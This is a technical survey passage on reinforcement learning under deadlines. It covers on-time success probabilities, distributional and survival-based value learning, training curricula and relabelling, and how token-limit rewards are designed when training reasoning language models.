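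Suppose the traveller with 30 minutes can also take a train, which takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2. The train averages 32 minutes and the two-leg trip with the fast road averages 28.1, so a policy trained for the mean takes the two-leg trip and arrives on time with probability 0.70. Its learned distributions give the train an on-time probability of 0.80, so a traveller who uses them to compare on-time probabilities takes the train. The best policy starts the two-leg trip and chooses the second road according to the time left, which succeeds with probability 0.85. The learned distribution gives the two-leg trip only 0.70 because it is based on always taking the fast road, even when the slow one is certain to be on time.

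Repeating the procedure solves the problem as long as the agent stores a separate distribution for each remaining budget. At the midpoint, the improved policy takes the slow road with 20 minutes left and the fast road with 10. Recalculating the distributions for this policy raises the two-leg trip's probability of arriving on time to 0.85, and the traveller then prefers it to the train. A single distribution at the midpoint can't describe both choices.

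*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 algorithm by Lim and Malik that uses the return collected so far to choose actions, but learns distributions that depend only on the ordinary state. The algorithm aims to improve the average of the worst outcomes rather than the chance of meeting a deadline, but a deadline version would have the same difficulty as the traveller with the train.

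### What dynamic programming can optimise without a clock

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade also asked which criteria dynamic programming can optimise exactly when the state doesn't include past rewards. They consider undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. Their idealised algorithm works backwards from the end, stores every distribution without approximation, and chooses the action whose distribution scores best in each state. They prove that this can find the best policy in every environment only if the criterion meets two requirements:

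- **Independence:** if distribution A scores higher than B, mixing each of them with a third distribution in the same proportions must not reverse the order.
- **Translation:** if A scores higher than B, adding the same amount to every return in both must not reverse the order.

The on-time probability meets the independence requirement, because the probability for a mixture is the average of the probabilities for its parts. It fails the translation requirement, as the two-leg trip shows. Each road's score is its probability of a total return of at least −30. After a 10-minute first leg, the slow road gives a return of −25 and scores 1, while the fast road scores 0.7. A 20-minute first leg subtracts another 10 from both roads' returns. The slow road's return falls to −35 and its score to 0, but the fast road still scores 0.7 because its faster outcome gives −28.

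So even an agent that knows every distribution perfectly can't always find the best policy for a deadline this way. Marthe and colleagues discuss quantiles, which fail the independence requirement, but they don't discuss the on-time probability by name.

Their main theorem says that the only continuous criteria that work are the mean and the exponential utility

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

along with criteria that rank policies in the same order. A criterion is continuous here if a small Wasserstein distance always means a small change in score. The proof starts from a classical result that a continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by the average of some function f of the return. Next, it compares a coin toss between returns of 0 and h with the certain return that has the same score. By the translation requirement, the two must still have equal scores after any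 amount is added to both. Differentiating this condition twice shows that f″ must be a constant multiple of f′, so f is either linear or exponential.

The on-time probability is not continuous, so this theorem doesn't cover it, although the translation requirement already rules it out. The theorem does help to explain discounting. With a reward of −1 per step, G = −T, and maximising the exponential utility with a positive λ means maximising

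E[exp(−λT)] = E[γ^T], where γ = exp(−λ).

This is the value of a discounted success reward, which is equivalent to a random deadline with a constant chance of arriving at each step. An agent doesn't need a clock for such a deadline, because the expected time until it arrives is the same however long the agent has travelled.

A negative λ instead penalises long delays heavily. In the original choice between the highway and the back road, γ = 0.99 per minute favours the highway and λ = −0.1 favours the back road, whatever the budget. The highway is right for a 25-minute deadline and the back road for a 30-minute one, so neither setting is right for both.

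Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional methods don't extend the set of criteria that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. They see other benefits, such as more stable learning. They also note that adding past rewards to the state avoids this restriction but requires much more computation.

### Distributions for each remaining budget

Ávila Pires and colleagues take that route. They add a quantity called the stock, c, which changes after each reward r according to

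c′ = (c + r)/γ.

For a deadline, the stock c starts at the time budget b, each reward is minus the time taken, and γ is 1, so c is the remaining budget. The agent succeeds if c + G is at least 0, where G is the return from that point on. For a general return threshold ρ, c starts at −ρ and always equals minus the return still needed. The algorithm keeps a distribution of G for every combination of state and stock, and chooses the action with the best score for c + G.

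They identify three conditions on the criterion. The table compares them with a hard threshold at 0.

| Condition | When their guarantee requires it | Met by a hard threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over states and stocks preserves rankings | Always | Yes |
| Multiplying all returns by γ preserves rankings | Always | Yes |
| A small change in the distribution causes at most a proportional change in the score (Lipschitz continuity) | Discounted problems with no limit on the number of steps | No |

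The second condition holds because multiplying a number by a positive γ doesn't change its sign. A formula in the paper for checking this condition needs a small correction, because it requires a constant α below 1 whenever γ is below 1, but a hard threshold needs α = 1. The threshold still meets the condition as defined, and Ávila Pires and colleagues treat it that way. A threshold at any fixed number other than zero would fail when γ is below 1, so the target has to be part of the stock.

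The third condition fails because of the jump at the threshold, and their example shows that this can matter. An agent can wait, which gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged, or finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Its goal is a discounted return above 0. Finishing after n steps of waiting gives a return of γⁿ, which is always above 0, so waiting once more always ties with finishing now, and an agent that breaks every tie by waiting never finishes.

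A real deadline avoids this problem if every action takes at least some minimum time, because the number of steps before the deadline is then limited. The guarantee no longer requires Lipschitz continuity, and the algorithm finds an optimal policy after at most as many rounds as an episode can have steps.

For one deadline, though, the full distribution is unnecessary once the state includes the budget. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn a criterion like meeting a deadline into an ordinary reward. For a deadline, their formula gives −1 on the step when the time used first exceeds the budget and 0 on every other step, so the expected return is minus the probability of being late. This ranks policies in the same order as a reward of 1 for arriving on time. The distribution is still useful for other questions about the same policy, such as how often it arrives more than 10 minutes late.

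They also give a criterion that no reward can express but that their method can optimise in undiscounted problems with a limited number of steps. Under this criterion, a policy scores 1 if its return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. With a deadline, a policy scores 1 only if it is certain to arrive on time. Maximising the on-time probability also solves this problem, because the maximum is 1 whenever some policy is certain to be on time.

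The researchers built a neural-network version called DηN and tested it mainly on small grids. In one test, they asked the agent for particular returns between −8 and 7, and a single trained network came close to each target, averaging 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8. This shows that the stock can steer an agent's behaviour, but matching a return is easier to learn than meeting a hard threshold because near misses still score well.

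Another test rewarded the agent only for return above a high target. If its first gamble failed, the agent could no longer reach the target, so every action had the same value and it moved at random. An agent with a deadline is in the same position once it can no longer arrive on time.

### Hazards and unfinished runs

Survival value learning, developed by Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, estimates the distribution of arrival times from recorded runs without bootstrapping. The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, and treats reaching the goal as the event.

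The network learns the hazard h(t), the probability of arriving on step t if the agent hasn't arrived earlier. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving on each step gives the survival probability:

P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose the hazards of the first three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability that the agent hasn't arrived is 0.8 after one step, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after two and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 after three. The on-time probabilities for deadlines of one, two and three steps are therefore 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7.

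These hazards could come from 20 runs. Four arrive on the first step, and training cutoffs then end 8 of the other 16. Of the 8 that continue, 4 arrive on the second step, 1 arrives on the third, and 3 reach a cutoff after the third. The estimated hazards are 4/20, 4/8 and 1/4, which give a 70% probability of meeting a three-step deadline. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would give 9/20 = 45%, and leaving out all unfinished runs would give 100%.

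Statisticians call the unfinished runs right-censored because their arrival times are known only to be later than the cutoff. Maximum likelihood training uses both finished and unfinished runs. A run that arrives on the second step contributes the probability of doing so, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A run cut off after the first step without arriving contributes 0.8, the probability of not arriving on that step. Training adjusts the hazards to maximise the product of these contributions.

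This works only if the reason for the cutoff is unrelated to when the run would have arrived. If the 8 runs had ended because a robot fell and couldn't continue, the correct on-time probability would be 45%, but the method would still give 70%. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a model that treats failure as a separate kind of event. Timeouts at the deadline don't cause this problem, because if every run lasts until it arrives or at least until the deadline, the share that arrives by the deadline is a direct estimate of the on-time probability.

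### What survival value learning maximises

Survival value learning does not target a particular deadline. It converts the distribution into the discounted step-penalty value described earlier, and trains its policy to increase that value. In the three-step example, assume that half of the remaining runs arrive on each step after the third, and let γ be 0.9. Each step that ends without an arrival costs 1, so the value is

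−(0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.199) = −1.60,

where 0.199 is the total for all later steps. An alternative that always arrives on the third step has a value of −(1 + 0.9) = −1.90. The method prefers the first option, although it meets a three-step deadline only 70% of the time and the alternative always does.

The distribution is also coarser for long deadlines. To limit the size of the network, the main version groups steps into intervals that get longer with time, and treats the survival probability as constant within each interval. With 10 intervals over 1,000 steps, the last one runs from about step 500 to step 1,000, so deadlines of 600 and 900 steps would have the same estimated on-time probability. This has little effect on a discounted value, which gives late steps little weight.

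Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a set of tasks in which agents learn from recorded data. They combined it with a policy that first chooses an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. The closest comparison is hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which uses the same kind of policy but learns its values by bootstrapping. The table gives average success rates over four random seeds, and its last column shows the best result among five other methods.

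| Task | Survival value learning | HIQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 74% | 65% | 16% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 66% | 49% | 24% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 81% | 12% | 3% |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 61% | 6% | 47% |
| Ant, large maze, "stitch" data | 31% | 67% | 18% |
| Moving a single cube | 14% | 15% | 68% |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 54% | 12% | 95% |

The largest gain over HIQL was in the giant humanoid maze, where reaching the goal can take up to 3,000 steps. The researchers attribute such gains to avoiding the errors that bootstrapping passes from step to step. They also suspect that the method did better in the giant humanoid maze than in the large one because it had 4 million recorded transitions to learn from in the giant maze and 2 million in the large one.

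HIQL did much better than survival value learning on the ant's "stitch" data, where the recorded runs are short and an agent has to combine parts of several. This is probably because bootstrapping can connect runs through the states they share, whereas survival value learning gets each arrival time from a single run. However, survival value learning did slightly better on the humanoid's stitch data.

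The hierarchical policy accounts for only part of the results. With a simpler policy, the survival method reached 45% in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 7% for contrastive reinforcement learning with the same type of policy. In the giant ant maze, the contrastive method did better, reaching 50% compared with 43% for the survival method.

These figures measure success within each task's time limit, but the agent was not given a deadline. An agent could use the learned hazards to choose the action with the highest probability of arriving within its remaining budget, but the hazards describe the behaviour in the recorded data, so it would face the same problem as the traveller with the train. C-learning avoids this problem by estimating the probability under the best continuation for each remaining budget. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues say that reducing the distribution to one value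 leaves much of its information unused, and propose risk-sensitive control as future work.

### Robots that lunge and fall

*Survival Reinforcement Learning*, from the same research group, extended the method to agents that collect their own experience, and found that robots trained to arrive quickly often couldn't stay at the goal. A simulated humanoid lunged at its target at full speed and fell over, and a robot arm hit a cube so hard that it slid past the target. With 32-layer networks, the humanoid reached its goal in every episode but spent almost no time there. An ant robot also overshot, but it was stable enough to turn back and spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

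The remedy is to count an arrival only when the agent stays at the goal for k steps in a row. The network then learns the distribution of the time until such a stay begins. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down before the target and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the target. The arm needed k = 20 to do well on both success and time at the goal.

A simple bound explains why this helps. Let T_k be the time until the agent begins a stay of k steps, H the length of the episode and p the highest probability, at any later step, that the agent is away from the goal. The expected time at the goal is then at least

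(1 − p)(H − E[min(T_k, H)]).

In tests with 16-layer networks, p was close to 1 for both robots when k was 1. With k = 32, it fell to about 0.43 for the humanoid and almost 0 for the arm. If the humanoid began its stay at the goal after 200 steps on average, the bound would guarantee 0.57 × 800 = 456 steps there.

The ordinary on-time probability does not account for falls after arrival. If the robot has to remain standing, the designer should include that in the goal and maximise P(T_k ≤ b). The augmented state must then also record how many consecutive steps the robot has been at the goal.

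The new method spent substantially more time at the goal than contrastive reinforcement learning in 7 of 12 tasks, using networks half as deep. In an ant maze four times its normal dimensions, it succeeded in over 80% of episodes, while the contrastive method succeeded in under 30%. Like survival value learning, the new method trains its policy on a discounted summary of the distribution of arrival times.

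### Distance in time and time at the goal

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) adds a measure of distance to the survival approach. Its network represents each state-action pair as a point and each goal as another point. If a run reached the goal after τ steps, training moves the distance between the two points towards −τ log γ. With γ = 0.999, a distance of 1 corresponds to about 1,000 steps. If the agent didn't reach a goal, training pushes the distance to at least 1,000 steps.

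This distance is a poor guide to action because it reflects travel times only from successful runs. Two actions that reach the goal in five steps when they succeed have the same target distance, even if one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. In an experiment where the policy followed the distance, the agent didn't learn the task at all. Bohlinger and Peters therefore use the distance only to help the network organise what it learns, and use the hazard model to estimate when and how reliably the agent arrives.

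This method uses a second part of the network to predict the probability of being at the goal at each future step, whereas *Survival Reinforcement Learning* requires the agent to stay there for k consecutive steps. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the discounted arrival value and the discounted time at the goal. The weight on time at the goal is the share of training examples whose episode ends early, for example through a fall, so it is larger when the agent falls more often.

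The researchers compared the method with *Survival Reinforcement Learning* and two contrastive methods on seven ant and humanoid tasks, using four random seeds and 100 million training steps. With networks of at least eight layers, it typically matched the best competitor's final result after 30 million steps. In the four ant mazes, eight-layer agents reached the goal in more than 97% of episodes, compared with 34% to 92% for the other methods. On the open humanoid task, every method reached the goal in over 90% of episodes, but the agent trained with *Survival Reinforcement Learning* lost more than 40% of the episode because it fell. Removing the new method's prediction of time at the goal reduced the humanoid's final time there by about 40%.

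In two ant mazes, predicted and actual discounted waiting times had a rank correlation of 0.99, but a correct ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities of meeting a particular deadline. Both survival methods failed on robot-arm tasks that the contrastive methods could learn. In these tasks, the goal is to move an object to a given position, but the object rarely moves early in training, so the recorded runs contain few useful arrival times.

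## Designing training episodes: starting budgets, relabelling and length limits

An agent with the right reward, a clock in its state and correct terminal values can still learn nothing if its training episodes all end the same way. The designer can avoid this by choosing where episodes start, how much time they allow and how the algorithm reuses recorded experience. Some of these choices only speed up learning, while others change the objective.

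### When a 0/1 reward gives no signal

Many algorithms adjust a policy directly by following the gradient of its success probability, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise that probability fastest. Let P be the on-time probability and let R be 1 for an on-time episode and 0 for a late one. For each episode, let

S = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, bₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ, bₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t in state sₜ with remaining budget bₜ. Moving the parameters in the direction S makes the episode's actions more likely. The policy gradient is

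∇P = E[R S] = P · E[S | on time].

The average of S over all episodes is 0, so the same gradient can be written as

∇P = P(1 − P) · ( E[S | on time] − E[S | late] ).

The bracket compares the actions of on-time episodes with those of late ones. The factor in front of it is 0.25 when half the episodes are on time and 0.0099 when 1% or 99% are, so the gradient is usually weak when nearly all episodes are late or nearly all are on time.

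The algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes. If all of them fail, every reward R is 0 and so is the estimate. Most algorithms subtract the batch's average reward from each reward to reduce noise, which makes the estimate 0 when all the episodes succeed too. At a success rate of 1%, a batch of 64 episodes contains no success with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%.

| Success rate | P(1 − P) | 16 episodes all end alike | 64 episodes all end alike |
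|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A success rate near 0 is a more serious problem than one near 1, because the policy is bad and has no way to improve. Near 1, the policy is already good, but the last failures are slow to remove if a designer needs 99.9% instead of 99%.

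### Choosing starting budgets and starting states

An agent that observes its remaining budget can train with many starting budgets, including some that are neither hopeless nor trivial. In the two-leg trip from earlier, a beginner who tosses a coin to choose between the fast and the slow road is on time in 17.5% of trips with an 18-minute budget, 60% with 28 minutes and 92.5% with 35 minutes. The best policy reaches 35%, 85% and 100%. A trained traveller is never late with 35 minutes and has little left to learn from those trips, so the most useful budgets become tighter during training. A designer can adjust for this by measuring the current success rate at several budgets and drawing most new episodes from those where the rate is between, say, 10% and 90%.

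Varying the starting budget also exposes the agent to more augmented states. If a traveller always starts with 30 minutes and always reaches the midpoint with either 20 or 10 left, they never learn what to do there with 15.

If w(b) is the probability that an episode starts with budget b, training maximises the probability of reaching the goal on time, averaged over budgets with weights w(b). An agent that observes its remaining budget and can act differently for each value doesn't have to trade one budget off against another, because the best action with 10 minutes left doesn't depend on how often episodes start with 30. An agent that can't observe its remaining budget has to find one compromise for all the deadlines, as it does under discounting.

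A curriculum changes the range according to a plan, usually from loose deadlines to tight ones. The agent may then stop trying actions it will need later. With a 40-step deadline, the certain 20-step path from the earlier example is better than the 5-step path that succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent abandons the short path. When the deadline drops to 10 steps, the long path always fails and the agent may get no reward. Including some tight budgets from the beginning avoids this.

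For methods that bootstrap, there is a reason to start with short horizons instead, as Naderian and colleagues intended for C-learning. They report that their way of choosing horizons also beat uniform sampling on the robot-arm task. But their printed formula favours short horizons late in training, so the result doesn't show which order is better.

A curriculum can also move the starting state, beginning near the goal and moving back as the agent improves. Suppose an agent must make 10 correct moves in 10 steps and has four options at each step. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts one move from the goal with one step left, it succeeds a quarter of the time. Once it gets that move right 90% of the time, it can start two moves away, where a random first move still leads to success in 22.5% of attempts. This requires placing the agent in chosen states,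 which is easy in a simulator but often hard with a physical robot.

Braun (2021), in *Getting to school on time*, used a version that doesn't require placing the agent anywhere. Every third episode began at the start. The other two continued from where the previous episode had stopped, with the clock reset, so the agent sometimes began with part of its task already done.

### Updating many budgets from one recorded step

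If the environment behaves the same way regardless of how much time is left, the algorithm can use one recorded step to update its estimates for every remaining budget, as in the taxi task with several clocks. For example, if the fast road takes 25 minutes on one trip, that trip counts as a failure for a traveller with 20 minutes left and a success for one with 25 or more. Harada proposed this method in 1997 and called it QT-learning.

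Braun combined it with reward machines, which are automata that track progress through a task, and tested it on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice. In the harder task, the agent had to collect three ropes in the right order and reach a friend within 15 steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a clock needed about 500,000 steps to learn a policy that earned any reward. The versions that updated their value estimates for every clock reading learned good policies from far less experience.

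Reusing steps takes more computation. With 15 clock readings and four stages of progress, each step of experience leads to 60 updates. Braun found no clear difference in how much the agent learned per update, so the reused steps were about as valuable as real ones. For long deadlines, he suggests storing only a random sample of the reused steps.

Relabelling fails if the environment depends on the time. A road that takes 8 minutes before rush hour may take 20 during it, so you can learn little from a trip with 30 minutes left about one with 10 minutes left. Relabelling suits methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. A policy-gradient method would need a correction, because a traveller with less time might have taken another road.

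The reuse is unbiased because every trip counts for every budget, whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose that of 100 trips on the fast road, 70 take 8 minutes and 30 take 25. For a budget of 8 minutes, the algorithm counts 70 successes and 30 failures. If it labelled each trip only with the budget the trip needed, it would record 70 successes and no failures for 8 minutes, and estimate the on-time probability as 1 instead of 0.7.

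### Hindsight relabelling and its bias

Hindsight experience replay applies a similar idea to goals. If a robot tries to reach point A and ends up at point B, the algorithm stores the run both as a failure to reach A and as a success at reaching B. An agent that never reaches its assigned goals still gets successes to learn from, and what it learns about nearby goals can help it with distant ones.

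The new label is accurate if each action always has the same result, because the same actions would reach B again. If the outcome depends partly on chance, a run that reached B by luck still counts as evidence that its actions lead to B, while runs in which the same actions led elsewhere get other labels and are never counted as failures to reach B.

This can reverse a choice, as in the following example. Lever 1 opens the red room with probability 0.1 and the blue room otherwise. Lever 2 opens the red room with probability 0.3 and a green room otherwise. The agent has pulled each lever 100 times while looking for the red room. It has pulled lever 1 another 1,000 times while looking for the blue room, which that lever usually opens. The agent stores each pull in memory twice, once with the goal it had and once with the room it reached as the goal.

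For lever 1 and the red room, the memory contains the 100 original attempts, of which 10 succeeded, and 110 relabelled successes. That makes 120 successes in 210 records, or 57%. For lever 2, it contains 60 successes in 130 records, or 46%. The agent therefore prefers lever 1, although lever 2 is three times as likely to open the red room.

Naderian and colleagues use ordinary hindsight relabelling in most deterministic tasks, but when outcomes are random, they choose goals independently of what happened in the episode. In the example, every pull of lever 1 is then equally likely to be given the red room as its goal. About 110 of every 1,100 of these records are successes, the correct 10%.

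Goals chosen this way are often out of reach, so the agent learns little from them. To limit this, they choose only goals that could be reached in h steps according to a simple distance measure, and set the learning target to 0 whenever the remaining distance exceeds the number of steps left. On the frozen lake, they use the grid distance and ignore the holes. They report that this significantly improves performance, but the method requires a distance measure that never exceeds the true number of steps, because otherwise the algorithm labels reachable goals as failures.

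### Token limits as deadlines

The largest current use of 0/1 rewards with a time limit is training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Each token is one step, so if H is the limit and T is the number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct answer, the expected reward is the on-time probability P(T ≤ H). The state is the text so far. Its length shows how much of the budget is gone, but the state determines how much is left only if the limit is always the same or appears in the prompt.

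In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) analyse how tight the limit should be. They define the relative budget as H/E[T], where H is the limit and E[T] is the mean number of tokens the untrained model needs. When this ratio is close to 0, successful answers are so rare that training needs a very large number of attempts. When it is very large, learning is stable but each round improves the model less. In their experiments, the best value was between 1.5 and 2.0.

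If T had an exponential distribution, relative budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 would give success rates of 78% and 86%. These are well above 50%, the success rate at which Bae and colleagues found training most effective in 2025, according to Wachi and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the reward. Wachi and colleagues give H − T + 1 for a correct answer within the limit, so successful attempts still differ from one another. This reward counts the deadlines from 1 to H that the answer meets, and its average is

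P(T ≤ 1) + P(T ≤ 2) + … + P(T ≤ H).

It therefore favours speed as well as meeting the limit. They point out that a fixed reward for the first correct answer would depend only on the probability of success.

A practical weakness of their measure is that the relative budget is 0 if the model has any chance of never solving a problem, because E[T] is then infinite. The theory therefore covers only problems with a finite E[T]. The measure does explain why a fixed limit becomes less useful during training. As the model gets faster, its relative budget grows, in one idealised case by the same amount each round. The trainer can then lower the limit or choose harder problems.

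### Truncated answers in DAPO

This kind of training usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so rare successes have a strong effect.

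The division also changes the objective. If groups are large and we ignore details such as clipping, the average update for a question with success rate p follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The best policy for a single question stays the same, but across questions, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, modified GRPO in several ways, two of which concern answers that reach the token limit. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. Correct answers received 1 and all others −1, so an unfinished answer counted the same as a wrong one. The expected reward is then 2P − 1, where P is the probability of a correct answer within the limit, and maximising it maximises P. Yu and colleagues consider the penalty for unfinished answers a source of noise,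 because it punishes sound reasoning that was merely too long.

Their first remedy is masking, which leaves truncated answers out of the update. This has the same effect as giving a truncated answer the average reward of its group. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, that average is 0.5, well above the −1 for a wrong answer. The model can therefore gain by running over the limit on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Masking makes sense if the limit exists only to save computing time during training. If the limit is a real deadline, a sound but late argument is a failure that the model should learn to avoid, and masking removes it from the update.

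Their other remedy is a graded penalty. It is 0 for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, the maximum length. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway along the slope, gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For correct answers, this is the same as setting a random deadline between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens and making the reward equal to the probability of meeting it. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so a model that can't solve a question gets a higher reward by stopping early.

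The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as changes were added one at a time. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at every question.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of truncated answers | 36% |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + graded length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
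| + replacement of groups with no mix of right and wrong | 50% |

The largest gain came from the last change, which addresses the signal problem directly by discarding every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, then sampling more questions until the batch is full. Such groups contribute nothing to the update, so replacing them with mixed groups strengthens the signal without changing its average direction. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 are mixed, so it takes about 107 answers to get each useful group. Yu and colleagues still reached the same accuracy sooner than without this change, because training needed fewer updates.

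The individual gains are uncertain. They depend on the order in which the changes were added, and the test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both treatments of truncated answers on a number puzzle, using a smaller model, and found that neither helped. Masking produced the longest answers and the graded penalty produced the shortest. The paper suggests that the penalty limited how much the model explored.

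### Training over many token budgets

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train a model to give its best answer whenever a user interrupts it. In each episode, the model generates up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, then writes a separate short answer from the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Training maximises a weighted average of accuracy at these four budgets, so unfinished reasoning can still earn reward.

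The model doesn't know the budget in advance, so the deadline is again random, now with four possible values that the designer chooses. With equal weights, three quarters of the reward depends on budgets below 8,000 tokens, which suits a service that may have to interrupt the model at any point but is a compromise for a user who always allows 8,000.

Checking the answer at several points also shows where the reasoning succeeded. Suppose the budgets have equal weights and a run gives a wrong answer at 2,000 tokens but the right one at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The return for a token is the reward still to come, so it is 0.75 for tokens before 4,000, 0.5 for those between 4,000 and 6,000, and 0.25 for those between 6,000 and 8,000.

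Budget relative policy optimisation then subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The baseline combines the run's own scores at earlier budgets with the average return of a group of runs on the same question. The group average has more weight early in the run, because the run has few scores of its own, but the run's own scores dominate later. The following example assumes that the group is right half the time at every budget, and that each step further back halves the weight of an earlier score.

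| Tokens | Return | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Training reinforces each token in proportion to the difference, so most of the credit goes to the tokens during which the answer became correct. Ordinary GRPO would give all 8,000 tokens the same credit. The baseline reduces noise without changing which policy is best.

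Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy on five test sets, first with the full budget of 8,000 tokens and then averaged over 32 budgets of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Training method | Full budget | Average over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
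| New method, more weight on larger budgets | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| New method, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Sampling budgets explains only part of the improvement. The version trained only for the full budget already gained 1.9 of the 3.0 points in the last column, and that gain must come from the rest of the method, which includes the new baseline and separate training for writing answers from unfinished reasoning. Equal weights added another 1.1 points across budgets but lowered the result at the full budget by 0.2 points. A drop there is expected from the objective, although a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance.

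### Putting the budget in the prompt

A model that is given its budget doesn't have to compromise between budgets. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put the budget into the state by adding to each question a request to think for n tokens, with n drawn uniformly from 100 to 4,000. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, neither with the exact on-time reward.

L1-Exact receives 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 for every token by which its length differs from the requested length n. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens, a correct answer after 400 earns 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. This reward trains the model to use up its time, which is useful for studying how accuracy depends on length but unsuitable for training a model to meet a deadline.

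L1-Max starts from the trained L1-Exact and treats n as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of length y earns

0.0003 (n − y) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

if the constant is the same as before. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8 and one that is 1,000 tokens too long still earns 0.2. Like the graded penalty in DAPO, this amounts to a random deadline, spread evenly over about 1,667 tokens on either side of n. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because a hard limit can leave a group of answers with no differences to learn from. Once the model usually stays within its limit, a designer could switch to a reward of 1 for a correct answer within n tokens and 0 otherwise.

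L1-Max was as accurate as a model trained with a 4,000-token maximum but no length control, and L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both were 20 to 25 points more accurate than S1, which cuts reasoning off at the limit or adds the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that the average answer length differed from the requested length by about 3% on mathematics problems and by 20% to 40% on other subjects. If half the answers were 20% too long and half 20% too short, this error would be zero, although half the answers would exceed the limit. A user with a strict limit needs to know the share of answers that are both correct and within it.

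*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a commercial model with the same two rewards. The prompts set a maximum length of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The developers trained with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps, then the upper-limit reward for about 100.

### Length rewards in 2026

Papers from 2026 still treat late answers differently. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small model to write software, gives a reward of 0.5 if the code is already correct when the agent hits a limit, instead of using masking or DAPO's graded penalty. This reward is too low if the deadline only requires correct code, because the agent has met it, and too high if the agent also has to finish by itself. Completed solutions longer than a set allowance lose reward in proportion to the logarithm of their length divided by the allowance, so going from one to two times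 the allowance reduces the reward as much as going from two to four. Failed attempts receive no length penalty, which avoids rewarding the agent for giving up early.

Other papers keep a penalty close to DAPO's. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) trains a model to reason about videos with a maximum of 4,096 tokens and a penalty that starts at 1,596. Below that length, only accuracy affects the reward. The penalty increases over 61% of the allowed length, compared with 20% in DAPO, so it puts more pressure on the model to be brief.

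*HMPO* (2026) comes closer to enforcing a strict deadline. A correct answer that exceeds the budget earns 0, just like a wrong one, and a correct answer within the budget earns more the shorter it is. But the budget adapts during training, so the model doesn't learn to meet one fixed limit.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which a correct answer that exceeds the target length receives a lower reward than a wrong answer. Under a deadline, both are failures and should receive the same reward. Ranking the late answer lower encourages the model to guess when it is running out of tokens. Guessing does no harm if only correct answers count, but it is harmful if users trust the answers they receive.

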